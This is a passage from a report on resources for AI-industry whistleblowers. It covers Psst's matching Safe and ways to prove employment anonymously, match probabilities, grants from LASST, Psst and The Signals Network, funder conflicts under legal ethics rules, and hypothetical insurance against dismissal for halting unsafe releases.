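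### Proving employment without giving a name

Anyone can claim to work at OpenAI, and a false deposit could trigger a match with a genuine deposit and cause a lawyer to open the genuine one. Websites usually check such a claim by emailing a link to the person's work address, but the employer could see that email. The Applied Social Media Lab built prototypes of three methods that are less visible to the employer.

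Many large organizations own a known block of internet addresses, so a device on the office network has an address that identifies the company. The lab's tool connects the device to a verification server but disguises the connection, so the company sees a visit to a popular website. The server then issues a signed token confirming that an anonymous person was recently on that company's network.

Small companies often have no address block of their own, and visitors can use the office network too. The disguise, called domain fronting, depends on the large networks that deliver web content, and Google and Amazon stopped allowing it in 2018. The method also requires an employee to contact Psst from work, which Psst tells people never to do.

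Employees can use a verified online profile to prove where they work. LinkedIn and GitHub, a site for sharing code, confirm some users' work email addresses. A browser extension can produce cryptographic proof that LinkedIn has verified an address at the company, while hiding the name and the rest of the address. This also works for former employees if they verified the address before they left.

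Company mail servers attach a cryptographic signature to outgoing messages. The lab's tool makes up a random grocery list, which the employee sends in an ordinary email from their work account to their personal one. They then upload the email to the tool, which checks the signature to confirm that the message came from the company and the list to confirm that this person sent it.

The lab has put a live demonstration of the email method online. The method leaves a copy of the grocery list with the employer, which could search its outgoing mail for similar lists if it knew how the tool worked. AIWI says that OpenAI has built a tool that uses internal Slack messages and email to identify employees who had access to leaked information, so such a search is plausible. Trapp notes that other harmless messages would work just as well, and a wide variety of them would make the search harder.

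For an AI employee, the verified profile looks like the safest of these methods, since it uses neither the company's network nor a new email. The Safe doesn't seem to include any of them yet. For now, Psst vets deposits for authenticity, according to Whistleblowing International Network's *Psst*. Psst's lawyers presumably do this by asking questions.

### How likely is a match?

Suppose ten colleagues share a worry, and each independently makes a deposit with probability *p*. The chance of at least two deposits is 1 minus the chance of none and the chance of exactly one:

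1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ − 10*p*(1 − *p*)⁹

If *p* is 0.1, the chance of no deposit is about 35% and the chance of exactly one is about 39%, which leaves 26% for two or more. If *p* is 0.3, the chance of two or more is 85%. Tripling each person's chance of depositing more than triples the chance of a match, so making the Safe better known among a developer's staff could matter more than improving the software.

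An employee deciding whether to deposit needs to know the chance that at least one of the others will do the same. With nine colleagues, this is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁹, which is considerably higher than the previous figure.

| Colleagues who share the worry | Chance that each deposits | At least two deposit | Someone who has deposited gets a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 26% | 61% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 85% | 96% |
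| 4 | 0.1 | 5% | 27% |
| 4 | 0.3 | 35% | 66% |

These figures assume that every pair of deposits matches. If the concern fits two tags equally well and each depositor picks one at random, the chance of a match among ten people falls from 26% to 17%, or from 85% to 73%.

They also assume that each employee decides independently, which is unlikely among colleagues. All ten may become more cautious if the company fires someone for leaking, or all ten may be angry about a reckless release. An employee who hears that a colleague has made a deposit may also wrongly conclude that another is unnecessary.

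Suppose the ten will consider depositing only if something shocking happens, and each then deposits with probability 0.5. If the chance of a shock is 60%, each person's overall probability is still 0.3, but the chance of at least two deposits is 59%, compared with 85% if they decided independently. A shared trigger can also make a match more likely. If each person's overall probability is only 0.01, independent decisions produce a match 0.4% of the time. If that 0.01 comes from a 2% chance of a shock, a match occurs about 2% of the time.

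Nobody knows the true value of *p* at any AI developer. Given 55 deposits in a year from all of technology and government, 0.1 may well be optimistic.

### The Microsoft case

Psst's best-known case began before the Safe existed. Holly Alpine helped organize a staff sustainability group at Microsoft that grew to nearly 10,000 members. In late 2021, according to Grist, a few of them wrote to the company's leaders about its selling cloud computing and AI tools to oil companies. They calculated that a single deal to help Exxon Mobil pump up to 50,000 more barrels a day could enable emissions 6.4 times the carbon Microsoft aimed to remove that year.

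Microsoft's president met Alpine and two colleagues to discuss the memo. In March 2022 the company said it would build specialized extraction tools only for oil companies that had promised to reach net-zero emissions by 2050. But the promise did not have to cover emissions from burning the oil, which can be more than 85% of the total. Alpine and a colleague resigned in January 2024. Alpine gave Grist an interview under her own name that spring, while the colleague stayed anonymous for fear of losing future work.

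In September 2024, *The Atlantic* published an investigation by Karen Hao. An excerpt in Slashdot's *Microsoft Pushes AI For Climate Solutions While Marketing To Oil Giants* mentions hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with 15 current and former employees and executives. Psst's *Microsoft's Hypocrisy on AI* credits Psst with helping Alpine expose the contracts. Microsoft had told Grist that technology could help the oil industry decarbonize, and that this meant balancing today's energy needs with developing cleaner methods.

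Gibson told TIME that Microsoft could not immediately tell who had supplied the information, and so could not target one person. That is plausible with so many sources, but the case is weak evidence for the Safe. The employees had met through an official staff group and raised the issue openly for years, and Alpine had already resigned and gone public. People who know about a secret test result can't look for allies in a staff group with 10,000 members. The clearest change in Microsoft's policy also came from pressure inside the company, two years before the article.

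### Cases from AI developers

AIWI has summarized 16 anonymous cases from March 2025 to February 2026, involving Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Six involve OpenAI and five involve xAI. The concerns include shortened safety tests, chatbots' behavior with children, and military use. AIWI drew on public reports, and its overview does not connect any of these cases to a match in the Safe.

None of the cases that Psst listed publicly in June 2026 came from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI or Google DeepMind. Psst may still have had cases from those companies, since the vast majority of its new clients want to remain anonymous. No public report has linked Psst to the three people OpenAI dismissed in the fall of 2026.

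One person who used the Safe, Attaullah Baig, had worked at Meta, which develops advanced AI. Baig, a former head of security at Meta's WhatsApp, sued the company for allegedly ignoring serious security flaws. Meta disputes his claims. Psst advised him on disclosure and helped him find an employment lawyer who would take the case at no cost to him. His lawsuit is about a messaging service rather than AI. He also went ahead under his own name without waiting for a colleague, so Psst helped him much as any other free legal service might have.

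Psst may still suit many AI insiders better than Whistleblower Aid. Psst accepts concerns about conduct that is dangerous or unethical but perhaps not illegal, and it has lawyers licensed in California, according to AIWI's *Psst*.

### If someone demands the key

The Safe is encrypted, but one of Psst's lawyers has access to the decryption key, and TIME points out that an opponent could sue to get it. Psst would reply that attorney-client privilege covers the deposits. It tells people that by choosing to be contacted, now or after a match, they confirm they are seeking legal advice. Someone who only saves a private record has not confirmed this and might have a weaker claim to privilege.

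Privilege also doesn't protect against hackers or a government that ignores the law. The Safe is slightly less secure than an app such as Signal because it runs in a web browser, so depositors have to trust the server that delivers the page.

Gibson accepts these limits but argues that the present situation is riskier, because it relies on a shrinking number of people who are willing to wreck their careers. That is a good reason for the Safe to exist, but an individual employee can also call a Psst lawyer on Signal and get privileged advice without leaving a written account on a server. Employees who instead leave an account in the Safe and wait accept some extra risk for the chance of finding an ally.

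The Rendezvous Protocol would reduce that risk. Before a match, a court could order Psst to hand over its key, but Psst would have no reports to use it on. The court would also need fragments from several independent servers, which would be harder to obtain if the servers were in different countries.

### When only a few people knew

The Safe hides depositors from one another, but the company can still narrow its suspects to the few people who knew a given fact. Members of small teams are therefore easier to identify, and the table shows that they also have the lowest chance of a match.

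Pooling works better when the information comes from different parts of a company. Suppose 200 employees can open the real test results and 200 can open the publicity plan, but only six can open both. If one person discloses both documents, they must be among the six. If two people disclose one document each, the company may spend weeks investigating those six before it realizes its mistake, and it then has nearly 400 suspects. Before choosing what to publish, the lawyers should consider that the six would be under suspicion for something they had not done.

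A larger group also has more people who might make a mistake or change their minds. The company could even plant a deposit by having a loyal employee describe a concern that managers suspect someone has reported, ask to wait for a match, and see whether a lawyer calls. Psst would not reveal the other person's name or account, but the company would learn from the call that somebody had come forward. Verifying employment would not prevent this, because the planted depositor does work there. A lawyer who questions both people carefully before mentioning a match has a better chance of preventing it, which is one reason to keep humans involved even after the software improves.

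### When the danger can't wait

Suppose again that each of ten colleagues has a 0.3 chance of making a deposit, but that the deposits are spread evenly over a year. Someone who deposits on the first day has a 96% chance of a match by the end of the year, but only about a 20% chance within the first month. If the company plans to release the model in two weeks, any match will most likely come too late.

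Psst says nobody has to wait. A depositor can ask for advice immediately, and Psst gives a Signal number for urgent cases. Its target of three business days is fast for a free legal service, though it could use up much of the time before a release. Hush Line's *Submit a message to Jennifer Gibson*, a contact page that runs on the same software as the Safe, tells people not to rely on it in an emergency.

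Waiting for a match makes most sense when an employee knows only one piece of a larger story, many colleagues might know the others, and no release date is approaching. The evaluator in the hypothetical case has seen the real results and knows the company is racing its competitors, so the evaluator should ask for a lawyer now. The lawyer can still check whether anyone else has reported the same thing.

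## Grants for legal bills and living costs

A free consultation can help the evaluator in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case decide what to do next, but it won't cover the legal fees for fighting a dismissal or the rent in the meantime. An AI insider can apply for a grant for those costs from LASST, Psst or The Signals Network. The three differ considerably in what they pay for, and the sums that outsiders can trace are small compared with an AI researcher's salary.

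### How an application works

The Signals Network describes its process in the most detail. According to its *Whistleblower Protection Fund*, whistleblowers can apply themselves, or a journalist or lawyer can apply with their permission. The whistleblower must have disclosed wrongdoing to the media or a public authority, or be in the process of doing so. The network's free advice is open to more people, including those who have not yet decided what to do.

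The evaluator would probably qualify while working with a lawyer on a report to the California attorney general. Someone who has only complained to a manager might not qualify, though "internally" is one of the form's options for how the applicant blew the whistle. Someone who has refused to work on a release but told nobody outside the company fits the definition least well.

In The Signals Network's *TSN Whistleblower Protection Fund Application* (2024), applicants are asked what they disclosed, how they disclosed it, and whether their employer retaliated. They are also asked how much money they need, what it is for, when they need it, and why they cannot pay it themselves. They must also list requests to other donors, any earlier help from the network, and any personal or professional relationship with people there.

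If most of an AI employee's wealth is in shares they can't yet sell, their grant application should say so where it asks about their own funds, and give the date of the next permitted sale, if there is one.

The network's legal director and staff first assess the application, considering the case's impact on the public interest and its human and financial side. If they support the application and the executive director agrees, a committee of three people from the network's two boards decides at its own discretion. A successful applicant signs a form accepting the grant's conditions and agrees with staff on how to send the money.

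AIWI quotes a processing time of one to two days, but the network warns on its own page that an application will take time to process. Two days may be possible in an emergency, though an applicant can't count on having the money that soon for rent or other urgent bills.

LASST and Psst have published less about who decides on requests. Psst uses what AIWI calls an internal eligibility process. Applicants can reasonably ask either organization who will read their request and how long a decision usually takes.

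AIWI recommends approaching one organization first, so that fewer people know about the case. If that organization can pay only part of the cost, it may be able to arrange funding for the rest. For example, LASST might pay the lawyer while another fund pays for therapy. Someone in a hurry can approach several organizations at once, but should tell each of them this on the first call.

An application is also a written account of the case that the employer may later try to obtain. In *Miller UK v. Caterpillar* (2014), a federal court in Illinois protected documents that a company had prepared for its lawsuit and shown to possible funders, but held that the company had lost attorney-client privilege over legal advice it had shared with them. Other courts may decide differently. It is safest for the insider's lawyer to draft the answers, describe the concern in general terms, and leave out any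 legal advice.

### LASST, Psst and The Signals Network compared

The table combines AIWI's descriptions with The Signals Network's own rules.

| | LASST | Psst | The Signals Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | AI employees, contractors and other insiders; also supporters such as relatives and journalists | Current or former technology workers, with priority for AI and technology cases | Whistleblowers in any sector who have disclosed or are disclosing |
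| Countries | US legal matters only | Worldwide | Worldwide |
| Proof of financial need | Not from whistleblowers; supporters must show it | Depends on the case | The form asks about the applicant's own funds |
| Legal costs | Lawyers, court costs, answering subpoenas, technical experts | Court costs and investigations; outside lawyers to a limited extent | Lawyers and court costs |
| Other costs | None | Living costs during proceedings, security, therapy, media and career help | Living costs, temporary relocation, security, therapy, media and career help |
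| Payment in advance | Possible, but it prefers to pay afterwards | Possible | Preferred |
| What it refuses | All non-legal costs | No type of expense ruled out | Long-term living costs; other limits vary |

All three also refuse to support illegal activity. AIWI says LASST will not help anyone who obtained information illegally, such as by hacking. An insider who has copied files should therefore ask a lawyer whether the copying was lawful before applying for money.

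LASST prefers to pay afterwards, which could cause trouble for someone who has just lost their salary. If a law firm wants $15,000 before it starts work, the employee has to pay it and claim it back, or persuade the firm to wait for LASST. AIWI says LASST can pay in advance if circumstances require it. An applicant with no income and no shares to sell has a strong case for requesting this at the start.

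LASST is unusual in also helping people around the whistleblower. For example, if OpenAI subpoenaed a former employee's spouse for text messages, the spouse could ask LASST to pay for a lawyer. LASST also lists "affirmative impact litigation" as a covered expense, meaning lawsuits that aim to change the law or a company's conduct as well as help one client.

The employee in the hypothetical case might need help from all three organizations. Suppose a law firm charges $25,000 to prepare a report and answer the company's first threats, and the employee needs $6,000 a month to live on. LASST could pay the legal bill, and Psst or The Signals Network could contribute to living costs. None of the three publishes a maximum or typical grant, so the employee could not include either kind of help in a budget before the organizations replied.

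### The uncertain status of LASST's fund

LASST's fund may be closed, so an employee would need to confirm that it is open before counting on it. *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund*, a Civic Tech Field Guide directory entry last modified on April 3, 2026, marks the fund "Inactive". AIWI's guide still includes the fund, but the guide's last listed change was in November 2025, so it does not contradict the later entry.

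The directory is not very reliable, however. Its entry for AIWI's guide names Psst as the parent organization, apparently by mistake. It also doesn't define "Inactive", which could describe a closed fund, a fund that has paused applications or a broken link.

LASST itself was still working. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta*, updated on July 7, 2026, describes a brief that LASST filed with 28 scholars and civil society groups to defend a California law that makes AI developers publish a summary of their training data. LASST's undated fundraising profile, *Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST)*, covers its court briefs, its research into xAI's corporate status and its campaign against OpenAI's restructuring, but not the whistleblower fund. That may only mean LASST wanted to show donors its most visible work.

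LASST does not seem to have published how much money the fund holds or whether it has ever made a grant. Some grants may be secret for good reason, since even a total could help an employer guess that one of its staff had received money. But LASST could publish the fund's size and say whether it is open without endangering anyone.

The size of LASST is the best available clue to how large the fund might be. Lucido's *Legal Advocates for Safe Science and*, a page compiled from tax filings, lists the whole organization's 2024 revenue as $756,000 and its assets as $668,000. The page also lists zero expenses alongside a $30,000 salary, so its figures may be unreliable. If LASST had spent all of those assets on legal fees at $902 an hour, the rate Kohn's firm charges for a mid-career lawyer, it could have bought about 740 hours, or a little over four months of one lawyer's full-time work.

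With that kind of money, LASST could pay for early advice to dozens of people, but it could not defend several employees through long lawsuits against a company such as OpenAI. In a first email, an insider can simply ask whether the fund is accepting applications and whether it could commit money to a case that lasts two years. Even if the fund is closed, LASST's lawyers may still be able to give free advice.

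### What The Signals Network can afford

Journalists, whistleblowers and lawyers founded The Signals Network. Its executive director, Delphine Halgand-Mishra, previously ran the North American office of Reporters Without Borders, which defends journalists. The network's clients come from governments, hospitals and banks as well as technology companies.

The Signals Network's *EPIC Support to Whistleblowers* gives its figures for 2024, and The Signals Network's *Impact Report 2025* those for the following year.

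| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for help | 151 | 556 |
| People supported | 40 | 79 |
| Share of requests leading to support | 26% | 14% |
| People given money | 13 | Not stated |

Requests more than tripled while the number of people supported only doubled. A serious applicant's odds are probably better than 14%, because some of the 556 must have had problems that no whistleblower organization could take on. In 2024, three-quarters of the people supported had come through a journalist, a lawyer, a former whistleblower or another partner. A referral may well help, but people with strong cases may just be more likely to know a journalist or a lawyer.

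Most of the people the network helped in 2024 did not get money. AIWI says dozens of whistleblowers benefit from the fund every year, but the network's own count is 13.

For July 2025 to June 2026, the network budgeted $738,000 in spending:

| Budget line | Amount |
|---|---|
| Personnel | $434,000 |
| Consultants | $146,000 |
| Whistleblower Protection Program | $105,000 |
| Overhead | $39,000 |
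| Travel | $14,000 |

Dividing the program's budgeted $105,000 by the 79 people supported in 2025 gives about $1,300 each, enough for about an hour and a half of a lawyer's time at $902 an hour. This estimate is rough because the budget year and the calendar year overlap by only six months, actual spending may differ from the budget, and the budget line may cover more than grants.

Most of the 79 may also have received no money. If a third of them received grants, as in 2024, the average grant would be about $4,000. People who got no grant still had help from staff, whom the network pays from a separate budget line. Adding spending on personnel and consultants brings the figure to about $8,700 per person, although some of that money pays for training journalists and other work.

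A grant of any of these average sizes would help a lot if someone needed a therapist or a week in a safe place, but it would not replace an AI researcher's income for long. If the employee in the hypothetical case asked for $6,000 a month for nine months, the $54,000 total would be more than half the program's budget for the year. Given that budget, the network's refusal to pay long-term living costs makes sense.

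Growing demand also put the fund under pressure in 2025. The network appealed to its supporters, who gave enough to stabilize the fund, but the network says it still needs more money. It planned for income of $856,000, $118,000 more than its spending, so it may have had some reserve for an expensive case.

Only one of the network's 79 clients in 2025 became publicly known, a former commander in a California sheriff's office who sued over alleged retaliation. The network lists technology and AI among the fields it covers but does not say how many clients came from AI developers. An AI insider may need to explain the technical background in plain terms.

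Psst has published less about its finances. Its initial $416,000 would pay five employees about $80,000 each for a year and leave almost nothing for grants. It has presumably raised more since, but it doesn't seem to have published the number or size of its grants. Its donation page, *We need you*, says Psst needs money to protect insiders and mentions legal advice, introductions to journalists and psychological support, but not living costs. An applicant who needs help with living costs should ask about it first.

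### When someone else pays the lawyer

A person who pays for a lawsuit may want a different outcome from the person bringing it. Suppose a developer dismisses an employee for reporting a danger, and a fund gives a law firm $120,000 to sue. Six months later, the company offers $1.5 million to settle if the employee stops talking about the case. The employee has no salary and wants to accept. The fund had hoped for a public ruling that would protect other AI staff, and the law firm wants the fund to hire it for the next case.

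The American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.8(f) deals with this situation. A lawyer may take payment from someone other than the client only under these conditions:

- The client gives informed consent, which means the lawyer has explained the arrangement, its risks and the alternatives.
- The payer does not interfere with the lawyer's independent judgment or with the relationship between lawyer and client.
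- The lawyer keeps the client's information confidential, including from the payer.

Model Rule 5.4(c) forbids lawyers to let anyone who recommends, employs or pays them "direct or regulate" their professional judgment in serving a client. Under Model Rule 1.2(a), the client decides whether to settle. The lawyer in the example must therefore report the $1.5 million offer to the employee, give advice in the employee's interest alone, and accept the offer if the employee chooses to. A grant agreement that let the fund veto the settlement would almost certainly put the lawyer in breach of these rules.

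These are model rules, and each state adopts its own version. California's Rule 1.8.6 requires the client's written consent but exempts lawyers working for a nonprofit that provides legal services to the public. A private firm that took a grant to represent someone in California would normally need the client's signed consent, but a nonprofit's own staff lawyer might not. The client can ask for the terms in writing in either case.

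The rules protect less well against indirect pressure. A lawyer who hopes for more work from a fund may describe a settlement a little less favorably than they otherwise would, perhaps without noticing. The rules also bind only the lawyer, so a fund that disliked a client's decision could decline to pay for the next stage, and the client might then have to settle for less. The best protection is a grant that covers a whole stage of the case, such as everything up to trial, and continues even if the client rejects the fund's preferred strategy.

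LASST says openly that it looks for cases that could set useful precedents, and it has opposed OpenAI over its restructuring and xAI over California's training-data law. An employee of either company may find LASST an unusually committed funder. But an employee who wants to leave quietly with a fair payment should tell LASST so before accepting a grant, and ask whether it would still fund them.

Legal bills can also reveal a client's plans to the funder, because law firms usually itemize their work with entries such as "call with client about meeting Senate staff." The lawyer should send the fund only a total and a general description, unless the client agrees to share more.

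Living costs usually have to come from someone other than the lawyer, partly because of the model rules. Rule 1.8(e) also generally forbids lawyers to give clients financial help during a lawsuit beyond the costs of the case. Lawyers may give modest gifts to poor clients they represent for free, but an AI researcher with valuable shares would rarely count as poor. An outside organization that isn't handling the lawsuit can pay the client's rent without breaking this rule.

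A fund could sometimes recover a legal grant and spend it on another client. If the employee wins and the court orders the company to pay the legal fees, Model Rule 5.4(a) lets the lawyer share those fees with a nonprofit that hired or recommended the lawyer. In the earlier example of a $360,800 fee award, a fund that had advanced $100,000 could get all of it back. The grant agreement should say whether repayment comes only from a fee award or also from the employee's own settlement. If it also comes from the settlement, an employee who recovers $300,000 for lost shares could owe the fund $100,000 of it.

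### Donors with AI shares or a position on AI policy

The rules on third-party payment apply once a lawyer has a client. They do not govern how a fund chooses whom to help, which is where a donor's interests could matter most. For example, a donor who owned shares in one developer might prefer a fund that helped employees of that company's rivals, and one who wanted stricter AI laws might prefer cases that would make good testimony.

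LASST has received money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* records a recommended $150,000 for LASST from Tallinn. An earlier round included $278,000. Grant records don't list donors' investments, so they don't show what Tallinn owns today.

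The money was for LASST's general support, and the announcement doesn't connect it to particular cases. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's process for awarding it also included some safeguards. Twelve outside evaluators rated the applications, and the recommendation for LASST came entirely from the six in the main group, though Tallinn could adjust the final amounts. LASST can collect $50,000 of the total only if it raises money from other donors. The fund says it introduced such matching partly to make the organizations it supports more independent.

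An Anthropic employee with a serious complaint might reasonably worry about this when going to LASST, more so if Tallinn could see applications or influence decisions on them. There is no public sign that he can do either. LASST could remove most of the doubt by publishing a rule that donors never learn who has applied. Its lawyers' duty of confidentiality already gives much of that protection to people who seek legal advice.

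The same 2025 round included recommended grants of $251,000 to AIWI, under its former name, OAISIS, and about $2 million to the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo runs. AIWI calls LASST one of three "vetted" organizations, and the two share a major donor. The vetting may have been sound, but an insider who wants an independent opinion of LASST could also ask an employment lawyer with no ties to these groups or their donor.

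The Signals Network has a wider range of donors and names them. Its 2025 report thanks the MacArthur Foundation, the Knight Foundation, *The New York Times* and the Future of Life Institute, among others. MacArthur Foundation's *The Signals Network* lists a $600,000 grant for general operations over three years from 2026. That is $200,000 a year, or about 23% of the income in the network's latest budget. A multi-year grant for general operations gives a donor little control over individual cases.

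The Future of Life Institute's contribution is harder to judge because the amount is not public. Its *2025 Grants* covers only some of its grants and does not include The Signals Network. The institute campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI and might especially welcome the network's help for AI insiders. The network's main safeguard against favoritism is its application process, which includes a three-person committee and a question about personal relationships. That process deals better with friendships between applicants and staff than with donors' wishes.

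Psst is the least open of the three about its funding. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Psst declined to identify its individual donors. About 96% of its start-up funds came in one grant from what it calls the Silicon Valley Community Fund. Semafor reported that Psst's money came from a private technology foundation and individuals. Both descriptions could be true if the foundation gave through a community charity, a common way to give anonymously.

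Donors to a whistleblower organization may have good reasons to stay anonymous, especially if they work in technology. But if they do, a client suing Meta or OpenAI cannot check whether a large donor owns shares in the company. Psst does not seem to have published a policy on this.

Psst says its board includes Mark MacGann, who exposed Uber's lobbying, and Ed Pierson, who raised safety problems at Boeing. Both would presumably object if a donor tried to influence a case. Another board member, Mary Inman, is a partner in a law firm that represents whistleblowers in government award programs. Psst refers some people to lawyers who work for a share of what the client wins, so a referral to Inman's firm could earn the firm a lot of money. There is no evidence that Psst steers clients there, and anyone it refers can ask for more than one name.

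Donors with AI shares will probably become more common. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI developers is coming to depend on those companies' valuations.

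A whistleblower fund may support disclosures that lose its donors money. If a donor holds $50 million of a developer's shares and a disclosure lowers the price by 2%, the donor loses $1 million, which is more than The Signals Network planned to spend in a year. Most donors would never mention it, but staff who know who funds their salaries may still hesitate to support such a disclosure. A fund can limit this risk by selling donated shares at once, taking only a modest part of its budget from any one person, and keeping donors out of decisions on cases.

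Donors can also cause problems for the people a fund supports. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* reports that OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits, including LASST and the Future of Life Institute. Many asked whether Elon Musk was involved with the organization or had funded it. An employee who uses a grant to sue OpenAI is likely to face similar questions, because attorney-client privilege does not usually cover the identity of whoever pays the lawyer.

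An applicant can ask each organization whether any large donor owns shares in the applicant's employer or one of its rivals, and whether donors can learn applicants' names. If an organization won't answer the second question, the applicant has a good reason to go elsewhere. The first question matters more to someone who will depend on the fund to pay for a two-year lawsuit than to someone who needs one month's rent.

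## Funds and insurance to cover the cost of a safety halt

A grant of a few thousand dollars can pay for early legal advice or a month's rent, but an employee who loses their job for refusing to work on a dangerous release may also lose several million dollars in unvested shares. A larger fund or an insurance scheme could in principle replace that money, but none seems to exist for AI employees, and the published proposals give few details.

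### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who worked on pre-training (the first and largest stage of training a model), resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the post had more than 115 million views within days. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, two short of the six employees had to stay before any shares vested. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) says he spent three years at the company, but that figure includes his time at OpenAI, where he still holds equity.

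The response to the Anthropic employee's resignation was mostly political. According to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), Anthropic's alignment lead, Evan Hubinger, supported him within hours and put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune then backed a bill that would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block models that create catastrophic risks.

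New York's city council invited Coxon to testify in October. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) describes a bill before the council that would give whistleblowers part of any fine recovered from an AI company after they reported a violation. Like other government awards, it would pay nothing for reporting a danger that involved no legal violation. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors but worried about what it might do later, so the bill would probably not have helped him.

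Nobody seems to have publicly offered to replace Coxon's shares or to compensate the three researchers OpenAI dismissed a few weeks later. Coxon's loss made him more credible. He pointed out to Mills that he no longer stood to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. If a fund had promised to repay him, skeptics could have said that he had risked very little.

But a colleague with the same worries, two children and no OpenAI shares might have stayed silent. Compensation could lead more people to come forward while making each of them slightly less persuasive. That is probably worthwhile for people with documents to show, but less so for someone like Coxon, whose warning depended heavily on people believing he was sincere.

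### What people have proposed so far

No published proposal seems to set out how to compensate AI employees for a safety halt. Some proposals describe how employees could halt work together, and others describe how to pay people who speak up, but hardly any combine the two.

The closest discussion of such funds is a comment on the forum post *What if AI safety employees unionised*. The comment lists protections that union contracts can already include, such as severance pay, strike funds and shares that keep vesting during a strike. It gives no amounts and does not discuss who would provide the money.

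The post doubts that an ordinary union would work. US employers do not have to bargain over business strategy, supervisors cannot join, and a company can permanently replace people who strike over pay or conditions. It suggests that employees instead sign an agreement to resign if their company crosses certain red lines. A third party would keep the names secret, tell the company how many people had signed, and perhaps decide whether the company had crossed a red line. Nonprofits could offer jobs to people whose visas depend on their employer, and a funder such as Coefficient Giving could pay the legal and sponsorship costs.

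The visa part of this plan would help people who already hold an H-1B from an AI developer. They have usually been counted under the annual cap, so they can move to any employer willing to sponsor them, and they generally have 60 days to do so. A nonprofit with a real job ready could save them from having to leave the country. The post gives a slightly different reason, that the cap does not apply to nonprofits, but the exemption covers only universities, nonprofits connected to them, and research organizations. The post does not propose replacing lost shares, and it acknowledges that nobody would give up millions of dollars over a minor breach.

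*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that researchers at the leading developers pledge to stop work on advancing AI for a set number of months if enough of their peers do the same. They could take unpaid leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. A website would show how many people had pledged at each company, without naming the companies. The proposal lists lost income, lost jobs and visas as reasons people might refuse, but offers no compensation.

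The ideas that do involve payment are for people who speak up. The commenter who wanted donors to repay part of Kokotajlo's loss hoped to encourage others to refuse exit agreements like OpenAI's, but the company's reversal made the payment unnecessary. A reader commenting on Schneier's *The Importance of Protecting Cybersecurity Whistleblowers* (2019) suggested "whistle-blower insurance", which would be similar to unemployment insurance but pay full wages to anyone fired for whistleblowing.

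Employers could also reduce the loss in advance. *Pay risk evaluators in cash not equity*, a 2024 proposal, would leave the people who judge whether a model is safe with no shares to lose. One commenter reasonably objected that if evaluators own as much equity as everyone else, their colleagues can see that stopping a release costs the evaluators money too, and may take the decision more seriously. Evaluators paid differently might also come to seem like outsiders.

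Donors have shown more interest in paying companies than in paying employees who halt work. The Chinese news item *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金* (杨, 2026) describes a prize of $5 million to $20 million for checks in which AI developers help an independent auditor inspect one another's models before release. Jaan Tallinn, who also funds LASST, is providing at least $5 million. None of the prize money is for employees who halt work.

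### What it would cost to insure 500 employees

An invented example shows how much money a scheme would need. Suppose a developer dismisses a researcher who has refused to work on a release, and the researcher loses:

- $3 million in unvested equity;
- $200,000 in pay while looking for another job;
- $150,000 in legal fees.

The total is $3.35 million per dismissal. Suppose also that 500 employees at several developers join a fund, that two of them halt work each year, and that each of those two has a 20% chance of being dismissed for it. The fund can then expect 0.4 dismissals a year, costing 0.4 × $3.35 million = $1.34 million. To break even, each of the 500 members would have to pay a premium of $2,680 a year, before running costs.

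People with millions in shares could easily afford an average premium of $2,680 a year, but claims would be uneven. With two halts in a year, there is a 64% chance of no dismissals, a 32% chance of one and a 4% chance of two. A single dismissal costs two and a half years of premiums, so a fund that started with no reserve would have a 36% chance of being unable to pay in full in its first year. To cover one dismissal from the start, it would need $6,700 from each member.

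If 40 members halted together because they had all seen the same alarming result, and the company dismissed them all, claims would reach $134 million, equal to 100 years of premiums. Even a 1% chance of this in a given year would add another $1.34 million to the expected annual cost and double the premium.

| Assumption changed | Expected claims a year | Break-even premium |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.34 million | $2,680 |
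| The fund covers only legal fees | $60,000 | $120 |
| The fund pays at most $1 million for lost equity | $540,000 | $1,080 |
| Six members halt each year | $4.02 million | $8,040 |
| Only the 100 members likeliest to halt join, and they account for both halts | $1.34 million | $13,400 |
| A 1% yearly chance of 40 dismissals at once, on top of the usual claims | $2.68 million | $5,360 |

Nobody has published data on how often AI employees halt work or how often their employers dismiss them for it, so the real premium could be many times higher or lower than in the example. The example's proportions are more reliable. Legal fees make up only about 4.5% of the loss and equity about 90%, so a scheme that leaves out equity is cheap but replaces very little of the loss.

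The four designs below are hypothetical, though most are adapted from existing schemes in other fields. Each is applied to the evaluator in Bullock and Arnold's invented case, who refuses to approve the model for release and loses their job a month later.

### A donor-funded indemnity

Donors could commit in advance to a fund that compensates evaluators who are dismissed for calling a safety halt. The evaluator would send the fund a dated written objection, the dismissal letter and the share agreement. A panel of perhaps one employment lawyer and two AI researchers would decide whether the evaluator had acted honestly and reasonably, and whether the halt had probably caused the dismissal. The fund would then pay legal bills as they arrived and a monthly salary for up to a year. It would replace the lost equity in installments, on the dates the shares would have vested.

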